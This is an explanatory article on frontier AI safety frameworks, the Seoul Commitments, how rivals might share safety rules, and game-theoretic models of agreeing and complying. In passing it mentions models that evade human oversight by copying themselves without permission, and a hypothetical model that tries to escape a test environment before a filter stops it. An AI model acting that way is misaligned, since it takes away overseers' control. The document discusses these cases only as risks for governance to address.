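# Shared AI safety frameworks and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

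## What an AI safety framework is and what it means to share one

An AI safety framework is a published document in which a company that develops artificial intelligence sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models, what limits it sets, and what it will do if a model reaches one of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. In May 2024 sixteen companies each promised to publish one when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) at an international summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such documents in 2023. Companies give their frameworks different titles, such as Anthropic's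 Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Each company wrote its own safety framework. Governments, companies and standards bodies have since tried to turn these frameworks into common rules, but it isn't obvious whether success would mean the same words, the same limits, the same tests, or only the same general aim.

### Frontier AI, severe risk and thresholds

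The companies that signed in Seoul defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The wording comes from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents. Under this definition, a model can stop being frontier AI without changing, because more advanced models appear.

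*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses a broader definition. It also sets no fixed limit on size or computing power, but it includes models at the frontier of a specialised domain, along with AI agents and robots built on such models. This matters quite a lot for biology. The Seoul signatories made no promise about a model that can only design proteins, because it is not general-purpose, but the broader definition could cover it.

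The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Seoul signatories did not define "severe", but ministers who met in Seoul a day later gave examples of severe risks in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They named models that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by copying themselves without permission.

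A threshold is the level of capability or risk that a developer considers intolerable without adequate countermeasures. For example, version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, has a "High" threshold for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same novices could do with the tools available in 2021. If tests show that a new model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must add mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk. It can filter the model's answers, guard its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to give anyone who copies them the model), and train it to refuse certain requests. Some risk remains because a determined user may still find a way around the refusals. The decision to release the model depends on whether OpenAI judges this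 residual risk small enough.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests lowers the risk but leaves most of the model's knowledge intact, so the model remains above the capability threshold. The Seoul signatories promised to keep *residual risks* below their thresholds, but the same text lets them define those thresholds by *capability*. Read literally, the promise compares risk with capability, which are on different scales. Most companies resolve this by treating a capability threshold as a trigger for mandatory stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages from Meta's framework that instead tie the critical threshold to whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a particular attack. Those passages also provide for an assessment of residual risk that takes mitigations into account.

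Developers train the models and write the frameworks. As the Seoul commitments use the term, a developer's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's home government is therefore that of the United States, although its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks; the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopt technical specifications under a set procedure.

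### Five kinds of text

People in this field use "framework", "commitment" and "standard" loosely, sometimes for the same document. The differences are easiest to see when all three address the same risk, as they do in this table. Every sentence in the table is an invented example.

| Kind of text | Invented sentence about a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon |
| --- | --- |
| Principle | AI should never help anyone to make a biological weapon. |
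| Voluntary commitment | Before we release a model we will test whether it could help a novice to make a biological weapon, and we will not release it if we cannot bring the risk down to a tolerable level. |
| Company framework | A model reaches Level 2 if it makes a person with one year of university biology substantially more likely to produce a known biological agent; we will not release a Level 2 model until outside testers have spent three weeks trying to get past its safeguards and failed. |
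| Technical standard | The developer shall give the same tasks to at least 40 novices who use the model and at least 40 who use only a search engine, and shall record the difference between the two groups' success rates. |
| Law | A developer of frontier AI shall publish and follow a framework that covers help to novices in making biological weapons; a court may fine a developer that fails to do so up to $2 million. |

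Governments, international organisations and companies all write principles, and they tend to choose wording that everyone involved can sign. In Seoul, the ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union listed transparency, privacy, accountability and meaningful human oversight, among others. It's hard to prove that anyone has breached such a text, and a breach has no consequences except perhaps embarrassment. The invented principle doesn't define help, so even a biology textbook could count, and it doesn't specify who has to do what.

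A voluntary commitment is a specific promise that a particular party makes without being legally required to. Outsiders can at least ask whether a company ran a promised test before release, but the company decides what level of risk is "tolerable". The Seoul Commitments are the main example. Their text in AGORA contains no penalty and names no body to hear complaints, so a company that breaks its word risks only its reputation.

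In its own framework, a developer has to spell out what it meant. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree; G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, wrote of an individual with only introductory biology experience. These descriptions are far more specific than a principle, but still mostly qualitative. Microsoft explains in its framework that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the science is young, and METR notes that xAI and Magic are unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Each company is the first to judge whether it has breached its own framework. It can also rewrite the document, and all twelve companies provide for updates. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

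The invented technical standard replaces the word "substantially" in the company framework with a procedure. Committees under a standards body write such texts, and an auditor can check a product or a company against them clause by clause. Carmakers have ISO 26262, on the safety of electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could argue in a structured way that a model is safe, notes a lack of relevant standards for frontier AI. Breaching a standard brings no fine by itself, but it matters where a customer or a regulator insists on conformity. Trade rules can also give standards more force. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point to a World Trade Organization agreement that requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic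 ones. They also observe that states and companies tend to use the drafting process to advance their own interests.

On this risk, a law is usually not the most precise of the five. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define their thresholds, but it doesn't set the thresholds. A reader who wants to know how much help to a novice is too much will therefore learn more from Anthropic's policy than from the statute. A law of this kind does let the state act against a developer that has no framework or ignores the one it has. Lawmakers used this approach before they applied it to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites British regulations of 1992 that require companies in the energy sector to produce written safety cases for offshore installations.

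So a more precise text is not necessarily more binding, and some texts don't fit neatly into one category. For example, companies choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the code falls under a binding law, the EU AI Act. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management in this field was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it legal requirements.

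### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Parties can share any of these texts more or less closely. Bucknall and colleagues, who studied which kinds of safety research rival states such as the United States and China could undertake together, use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared viewpoints, or agree to pursue common goals, "independently and in parallel". Collaboration means that they pursue a shared goal jointly.

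Bucknall and colleagues' example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which the signatories reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses without any joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. They acknowledge in a footnote that scholars have reached little consensus on these terms, and the World Internet Conference uses them differently. It defines "coordinated governance" as cooperation on evaluation, verification and incident response, with shared evidence about risks. Much of that would count as collaboration under Bucknall and colleagues' definitions.

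Both examples are mixed cases. In the AI Seoul Summit's statement, which otherwise only records agreement, the ministers also planned to work together on sharing evaluation datasets through their institutes and developing guidelines for safety testing.

The joint testing included a good deal of parallel work. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests". To test hacking skills, US AISI used 40 public challenges, while UK AISI used 47 that it selected itself, 32 of them private. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. A few weeks later, the two institutes again ran independent tests on OpenAI's o1 model, but they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The distinction between collaboration and parallel work still seems worth keeping, but it applies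 better to single activities than to whole documents or exercises, because work published under a joint title can include both agreement on how to read a result, which is collaboration, and each institute's private tests, which are not.

In a harder hypothetical case, a company in California and one in Abu Dhabi publish frameworks in the same month. Their biological thresholds match almost word for word, though nobody at either company has spoken to anyone at the other.

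On the definition above they have not coordinated, because neither has acknowledged a shared view or agreed to a common goal. They have converged. This is not far-fetched: the real thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI both turn on people with a "basic" technical background, and companies that read the same research on biological weapons may well arrive at similar sentences. They may also copy from the same place. METR's *Published company policies* offers example drafts of safety frameworks to developers, so two companies could start from one template and never exchange a word. A common template explains the likeness without making it an agreement. (If each company adopted the template *because* others were using it, one could argue that it had acknowledged a shared viewpoint. The definition is loose enough to go either way.)

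If both companies have also signed the Seoul Commitments, they are coordinating, even though they still haven't talked to each other, because they have publicly agreed to a common goal and each pursues it on its own.

The difference matters when one of the companies changes its threshold. A company that merely converged with another can loosen its threshold at any time without explaining why. A Seoul signatory has promised to explain the reasons for such changes in public updates. If the two companies had collaborated, for example by running one trial with novices and deriving the threshold from its results, either could still abandon the threshold, but it would have to dispute evidence it had helped produce.

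Frameworks can also use the same words but have different limits. OpenAI compares its novices with people who have the tools of 2021. Bengio and colleagues note that some other companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Two companies could use the same sentence about "meaningful" help and test the same model when rival models already offer that help to anyone. The company with the 2021 baseline would find that the model has reached the threshold, while the company that looks at marginal risk would find that it has not.

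## Why written rules are easier to agree on than joint testing or shared infrastructure

Two rival governments that want to make AI safer can write rules together, test models together, or share the computers and software that safety research needs. Bucknall and colleagues argue that writing rules is among the safest of these options because it mostly draws on what both sides already know, whereas joint testing requires them to reveal information to each other. Their argument is about states, but competing companies face much the same choice.

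### What rivals gain and what they risk

Bucknall and colleagues start from the premise that rivals sometimes gain by cooperating on technology that matters to their security. Some risks cross borders, so neither side can manage them alone. Uncertainty about what the other side is doing can lead to unintended escalation. Some projects also cost more than a single country wants to pay, which is one reason the American and Russian space agencies share the International Space Station.

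A country that is ahead may even share the design of a safety device with a rival. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides saw the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

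Their other Cold War-style example is the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty specified the sensors and their resolution in advance, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight, so each side knew what the other could see. Neither case is a close precedent for a shared safety framework, since the Americans handed over a design and the Open Skies members ran an inspection scheme. But both suggest that rivals can cooperate on safety without revealing what they most want to hide.

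Bucknall and colleagues weigh these gains against four risks. First, safety research can make the best models everywhere more capable, and possibly more dangerous. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a safety technique that also improves the model's performance. Second, cooperation can help a rival more than oneself, which worries whichever side is ahead. Third, it can expose secrets about things other than AI. Two countries that want to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to their digital infrastructure may have to describe that infrastructure to each other. Fourth, it can let a malicious partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software that both sides use.

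### How four areas of work compare

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of technical work against each risk. They use "verification" to mean ways to check claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including safety frameworks and technical standards. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of a model's abilities and safety. The table gives their ratings and summarizes their reasons.

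| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more than oneself | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal: the work confirms claims about a system and mostly doesn't improve it | Minimal: the parties can limit checks to properties they all know already | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require knowledge of the other side's hardware | Minimal to moderate: a rival could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
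| Protocols | Minimal: drafters write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can keep to subjects they all understand | Minimal: drafters rely on widely known facts and can leave out national security matters | Minimal: drafters don't handle AI systems, though some parties have used standards to advance their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general-purpose tools can also speed up work on capabilities | Minimal to moderate: a rival can use the tools for its own models, though its partners may notice | Moderate: building on existing national systems may mean describing them | Moderate: a rival could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor |
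| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: testers may share ways to draw out a model's full abilities, but this adds little compared with direct work on capabilities | Minimal to moderate: a rival can learn those techniques | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking involve specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a rival access to the model |

Three of the four ratings for protocols depend on the premise that drafters codify knowledge all parties already have. If so, a protocol contains nothing that could advance the frontier, help a rival catch up, or reveal a secret. The rating for harm has a different basis, which is that people who only draft a text have no access to a model or data centre and so have nothing to sabotage.

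The ratings are preliminary judgements, and none is higher than "moderate". Bucknall and colleagues add that governments need not avoid joint work on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification rates almost as well as protocols, even though it is highly technical. The researchers think developers could reduce the danger of backdoors by building verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The comparison therefore favours work on claims and procedures in general, not only written rules, over work that gives a rival access to machines or to expert knowledge about weapons.

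Bucknall and colleagues also compare only the risks of each area, leaving the benefits to later research. This matters because a text can be harmless simply because it says almost nothing. A one-line declaration that AI should be safe would rate "minimal" in all four columns. Low risk helps to explain why rivals find it easy to agree on a text, but it doesn't show whether the text is worth having.

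### What rivals could write down together

Bucknall and colleagues propose four kinds of protocol, and their main premise fits some of them better than others.

Safety frameworks are the obvious candidate for shared written rules. Governments could agree on criteria for judging them, methods for assessing risk, thresholds, and what should happen when a model reaches one. Bucknall and colleagues expect agreement to be easier if a rule describes an outcome instead of an action. To take an invented example, "a criminal gang must not be able to steal the model's weights" describes an outcome, while "the developer must store the weights on computers of a specified design" describes an action. Under the outcome rule, two rivals can protect their weights in different ways and keep their methods to themselves, but an outsider will find it harder to check whether either has succeeded.

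The premise that the knowledge already exists is doubtful for AI safety. Drafters can codify a threshold only if somebody knows where it should be, and Microsoft says it avoids numerical thresholds because the science is still young. Negotiators would therefore have to decide some questions that nobody has yet answered.

Negotiators can agree on what counts as an AI incident without disclosing any real incidents, although the reports themselves may be sensitive. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies and governments keep to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be before someone has to report it, and who should receive which details. Suppose a model tries to break out of a test environment and a filter stops it. A country that counts attempts would record an incident,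 but one that counts only actual damage would not, so nobody could meaningfully add up their totals.

For the security of model weights, Bucknall and colleagues point to the standards for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data, which countries developed through the International Organization for Standardization. Those countries agreed on common security requirements while each kept its own secure implementation. AI developers could have similar specifications for the hardware that protects weights, along with methods that let an inspector check the protection without seeing the weights. This is the closest historical parallel to a shared safety framework, because it produced a written standard. But the proposal also includes joint research into new cryptographic methods, which aims to extend knowledge as well as codify it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that such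 work must not reveal weaknesses in existing systems. A rating of "minimal" seems too low for this research.

The remaining candidate is the joint review of research. The European Union, the United Nations and thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024. A review contains findings instead of procedures, so it is an odd member of the category, but it fits the premise best because the reviewers mostly summarise published work. Bucknall and colleagues fear political pressure on the reviewers to serve national interests.

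### Detail, testing and capture

The premise of shared knowledge may hold less well for more useful protocols. Bucknall and colleagues concede that the danger of exposing secrets depends on a protocol's subject and level of detail, yet they also want governments to make existing protocols more detailed, which could increase that danger. A rule that developers must test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons reveals nothing, but it leaves each developer free to run an easy test. A stricter rule would have to list the tasks that a novice must complete, and a list of the steps that really stop novices would help anyone who wanted to make the weapon.

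One proposed remedy is to leave sensitive subjects out. That works for incident forms, but in joint testing it would exclude some of the subjects that safety frameworks exist to address, such as biological weapons. The cryptographic standards suggest a better approach. Countries could agree on how many novices to recruit, what to compare them with and how to measure success, while each kept its own list of tasks secret. One country's tasks might be easier than another's, so the results wouldn't be strictly comparable, but they would be much more comparable than results from tests with nothing in common.

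Thresholds also depend on tests that rivals find harder to share. If a framework forbids the release of a model that gives novices substantial help, someone has to measure that help. Bucknall and colleagues class this work as evaluations, for which their rating for exposing secrets rises to "moderate". Testers need expert knowledge of weapons or hacking. They also need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and those techniques can improve the model in ordinary use. For example, testers got better results on many tasks by telling models to think step by step, and developers of some reasoning models have since added this to the models' standing instructions.

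Thresholds look safe to negotiate partly because the table lists the work of applying them in a separate row. A threshold may still be easier to agree on than the test for it, but agreeing on the threshold may leave most of the difficulty for later.

However, some joint work on testing is fairly safe. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in sharing general software for running evaluations, such as the British institute's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, because a country can share the software and keep its test questions private. Rivals can also work together to study whether a model produces false or biased content, which they can do without discussing weapons. Early trials suggest that secure computing environments can keep test data private during an evaluation. The variation within each row may therefore matter more than the differences between rows, since a common program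 for running tests could easily be less risky than a detailed protocol on biological weapons.

A party can also gain from a protocol by controlling how others draft it. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors have largely pushed through standards that suit them at the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They add that the World Trade Organization's rule in favour of international standards then gives those actors a pretext for imposing the standards on foreign companies in China. But they consider such misuse "more the exception than the rule" and think the most influential standards bodies continue to work well.

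That reply addresses how often a single country's companies and officials abuse the process. It is less reassuring about what would happen if a government or a large developer, Chinese or otherwise, succeeded in abusing it in AI safety. A company whose own testing method became the international standard could keep that method while its competitors rebuilt theirs, and it might secure a threshold that its next model was unlikely to reach. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that politics could lower the scientific quality of protocols, but they rate the opportunity for harm as minimal, mainly because drafters can't tamper with AI systems. This is reasonable if harm means sabotage, but a standard shaped to favor one developer or government could also do damage.

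### Areas of mutual interest

Researchers and developers from competing countries have taken up the same idea under the name "areas of mutual interest". More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss research priorities, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), defines these areas as research products and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. It compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for aircraft orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. Its first example is carefully defined risk thresholds. It also includes certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, which makes its list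 broader than a ranking by risk alone would suggest.

After another meeting in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The contributors say that, except where sensitive intellectual property is involved, agreeing on research priorities and sharing many of the results often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". For biological and chemical weapons, they ask for practical thresholds paired with studies of how much a model helps an attacker, which supports the objection that a threshold is of little use without a test.

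The Singapore reports show that the idea appeals to people on both sides of the rivalry. They don't independently confirm it, because the contributors took it from Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, helped to produce both reports. The Boeing comparison is also limited, because sharing a threshold can be in everyone's interest even when obeying it is not. A developer loses little by telling its competitors where its threshold lies, but it may lose months of sales if it stops there while they carry on.

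Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, analyses this difference between agreeing and obeying. Earlier political scientists had tended to sort subjects such as trade and arms control into those where states struggle to agree on terms and those where they are tempted to cheat. Fearon argues that nearly every subject involves both problems, because states first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt and then have to enforce it. Two invented examples, simpler than his own model, show how the two problems differ.

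### Illustration 1: choosing between two rulebooks

Countries A and B both want a common rulebook for testing AI models, but each has drafted one that suits its own companies. In every round (a year, say), each country chooses which rulebook to use. The table shows the payoffs, with A's first.

| | B uses A's rulebook | B uses B's rulebook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A uses A's rulebook | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
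| A uses B's rulebook | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If countries A and B use different rulebooks, neither can rely on the other's test results and both get 0. If they settle on A's rulebook, B gets 2 and would get 0 by switching back to its own, so B has no reason to cheat. The same is true of A if they settle on B's. Neither agreement needs inspectors or penalties, because each country would lose by leaving it.

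Agreement may still take a long time. B could accept A's rulebook today and receive 2 in every round, or refuse in the hope that A will give way. How long B would wait depends on its patience, which economists express as a discount factor *d* between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round is worth *d* times the same payoff now. If B knew that A would give way after *n* rounds, B would gain by waiting whenever 3*d*ⁿ is greater than 2. B would therefore wait up to 3 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 40 with a discount factor of 0.99. A can make the same calculation, so two patient countries may spend years without a common rulebook.

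Fearon reaches this conclusion with a fuller model, in which neither state knows exactly when the other will give in. In one of his numerical examples, a state values its preferred deal 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount future payoffs by 10 percent a year. Even in the model's slowest outcome, the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. If leaders discount by only 5 percent, the same formula gives about 39 percent. Fearon assumes that only two deals are possible, and he admits that theory gives no clear answer when the parties can also propose compromises. Drafters of safety rules usually can, and they may choose a vague word that fits both sides' rulebooks. This gets them an agreement sooner but postpones the choice between the two.

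### Illustration 2: keeping a costly promise

Suppose A and B have agreed on a safety duty that costs money, such as delaying every release until outside testers have finished. Each does better if both comply than if neither does, but each does best by releasing early while the other waits.

| | B complies | B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cheats | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Economists call this game the prisoners' dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats. But if the rounds continue indefinitely, the threat of retaliation can keep both sides complying. Suppose that each side complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, then cheats forever, and that discovery takes *k* rounds.

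A side that always complies receives 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A side that cheats receives 4 in each of the first *k* rounds and 2 in every round after that, which is worth (4 − 2*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when 3 is no smaller than 4 − 2*d*ᵏ, or in other words when

*d*ᵏ ≥ 1/2.

A payoff that arrives when others discover the cheating must be worth at least half as much as the same payoff today.

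| Rounds before discovery (*k*) | Smallest discount factor that keeps both sides honest |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

The payoffs are the same in every row of the table, but the delay in spotting cheating grows from row to row. Even fairly impatient parties would keep a promise if they could spot cheating at once, but only very patient parties would keep it when the delay is long. A developer that expects the next few months to decide who wins the market is not patient in this sense.

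Fearon derives a condition of the same form. States are more likely to keep an agreement if they care about the future, discover violations quickly, gain little in the short term from cheating, and would be hurt by a breakdown. He predicts that if states expect any deal to be unenforceable, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, not bargain at all, or "commit" to vague agreements for various political purposes.

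Patience makes it easier to keep an agreement but harder to reach one. In the two illustrations, countries with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the safety duty even if discovery took four rounds, but they might each hold out for three rounds over the rulebook. With a discount factor of 0.6, neither would hold out for even one round, and both would break the safety duty. So when rivals agree on a text quickly, an outsider can't tell from the speed whether they did so because the text is harmless, as Bucknall and colleagues' argument implies, or because nobody expects it to make any difference.

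Verification therefore matters more for burdensome promises than its place beside protocols in the risk table might suggest. Bucknall and colleagues discuss methods for checking how much computing power a developer has used, whether a particular set of data went into a model, and whether an auditor has reported results accurately. Any of these could reveal a broken promise sooner. However, verification's good rating reflects the low risk of developing such methods together, and the methods themselves are mostly immature. Bucknall and colleagues describe work on verifying the use of computing hardware as nascent, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification as "severely underdeveloped" for language models.

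Retaliation in kind is also an awkward threat in AI safety. If A discovers that B has skipped its tests, A can respond by skipping its own, but that makes A's models more dangerous to A as well. This problem doesn't appear in the payoffs above because they assume that A prefers mutual cheating to complying alone. If A would rather go on testing whatever B does, B has no retaliation to fear, and the penalty would have to come from somewhere else, such as a court or a customer who refuses to buy.

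### Promises that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance with an agreement often shows only that the parties promised what they would have done anyway, not that the agreement works. They were responding to what they call the managerial school, scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars argued that when a state does fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond its control. They recommended consultation, technical help and openness, with little role for punishment.

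Downs and colleagues accept most of the findings but not the advice. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts as few wrong notes in her own district as in one that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments choose treaties in a similar way, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break.

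Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its *depth of cooperation*, which Downs and colleagues measure by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Greater depth raises the temptation to cheat. In Illustration 2, suppose that a stricter safety duty raises the payoff for mutual compliance from 3 to 4, but also raises the payoff for cheating on a complier from 4 to 8. The condition for honesty changes from *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/2 to *d*ᵏ ≥ 2/3. If discovery takes four rounds, the parties now need a discount factor of about 0.90 instead of 0.84. They are therefore less likely to keep the stricter duty, even though both would be better off if they kept it.

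Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of two states that begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a violator faces two periods of punishment. A deeper cut needs a longer punishment, and with the discount factor they use, even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues is suggestive but mixed. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and its successor allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Montreal Protocol, an agreement to protect the ozone layer, mostly codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, according to an analysis they quote. By contrast, the Washington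 Naval Treaty of the 1920s set demanding limits on warships, and its members repeatedly broke them. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced. When trade agreements later became deeper, governments also strengthened the penalties. The World Trade Organization authorises retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously reject it.

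The main exceptions are the treaties from the end of the Cold War, which cut nuclear and conventional forces deeply without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties. This is a fair point, but it also shows a weakness in their measure. Depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without the agreement, so people who disagree about the guess will disagree about the depth.

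It is fairly easy to guess how much some promises change what AI companies do. Bucknall and colleagues count 13 developers that agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework after others had already done so. Those 13 had to write a document, while Anthropic had published its framework eight months earlier and had to do nothing new to meet the promise to have one. A promise to keep residual risk below a threshold could require a much bigger change, because a company might have to hold back a finished model while its competitors sell theirs.

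## Voluntary promises by AI developers from 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and December 2026, AI developers made a series of public promises about safety. Some were commitments and others were closer to statements of intention. Two invented sentences show the difference:

- "The industry is determined to work with outside experts on safety."
- "Company X will let the British AI Security Institute test each new model for two weeks before release, and the institute may publish what it finds."

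Only the sentence about Company X is a commitment. It has a named party making the promise, an act that outsiders can check, a date (here, the release of a model) and someone to whom the company owes the act.

It's often hard to tell to whom a company owes its promise, but it helps to ask who could release the company from it. When a tenant promises a landlord to repaint a flat, only the landlord can release the tenant. A company that can release itself by editing its website has announced a policy and hasn't really promised anyone anything.

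A promise can pass all four tests and still require very little. The tests don't measure what Downs and colleagues call depth, which is how far an agreement changes what the parties do.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

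The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments of very uneven quality. The companies promised red-teaming for all major public releases, in which people inside and outside the firm attack a model to look for dangerous behaviour. The testers would look at whether the model lowers the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it helps hackers, and whether it can copy itself. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, with the safety evaluations they had run and the limitations they had found. Once a model is released, anyone can check whether its report exists. But the companies may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that they think it irresponsible to disclose, so when a report contains little, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company withheld findings or had few to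 report.

Other promises are harder to check. The companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs require it, but nobody outside the companies can see who has access. They also promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, and to support research on problems such as climate change and cancer. It's hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had broken either promise.

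Where a July 2023 commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models that are more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models then released, so these clauses didn't apply to the best models the companies already offered. It's also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of each release. If it refers to July 2023, almost every leading model of 2026 is in scope. If it refers to the day of release, a company whose new model is slightly weaker than a rival's has no duty under these clauses to test it or report on it.

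The commitments are weakest on whom the companies owe. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to do right by the public, but it gave nobody the job of hearing complaints. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press report carried as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) observed that some commitments called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies "intend" to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. In principle, then, ending the arrangement is up to lawmakers, though the companies only stated an intention to wait for them.

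### Company policies and the Bletchley summit

Anthropic alone made the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. They take effect when a model reaches a specified threshold, rather than on a set date. But Anthropic can release itself from them by amending the policy.

In the same month Michelle Donelan, then the British Technology Secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Six did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, as listed in the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request worked well in that these companies met a fixed deadline and anyone could check that they had. But she had asked only for documents, and each company decided what its own would contain.

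On the same day, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might include. Six of its nine processes, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights, come from the promises that companies had made in July. The government added two more: monitoring for misuse and checking training data for material that could make a model dangerous. The ninth, "responsible capability scaling", is the method behind most later safety frameworks.

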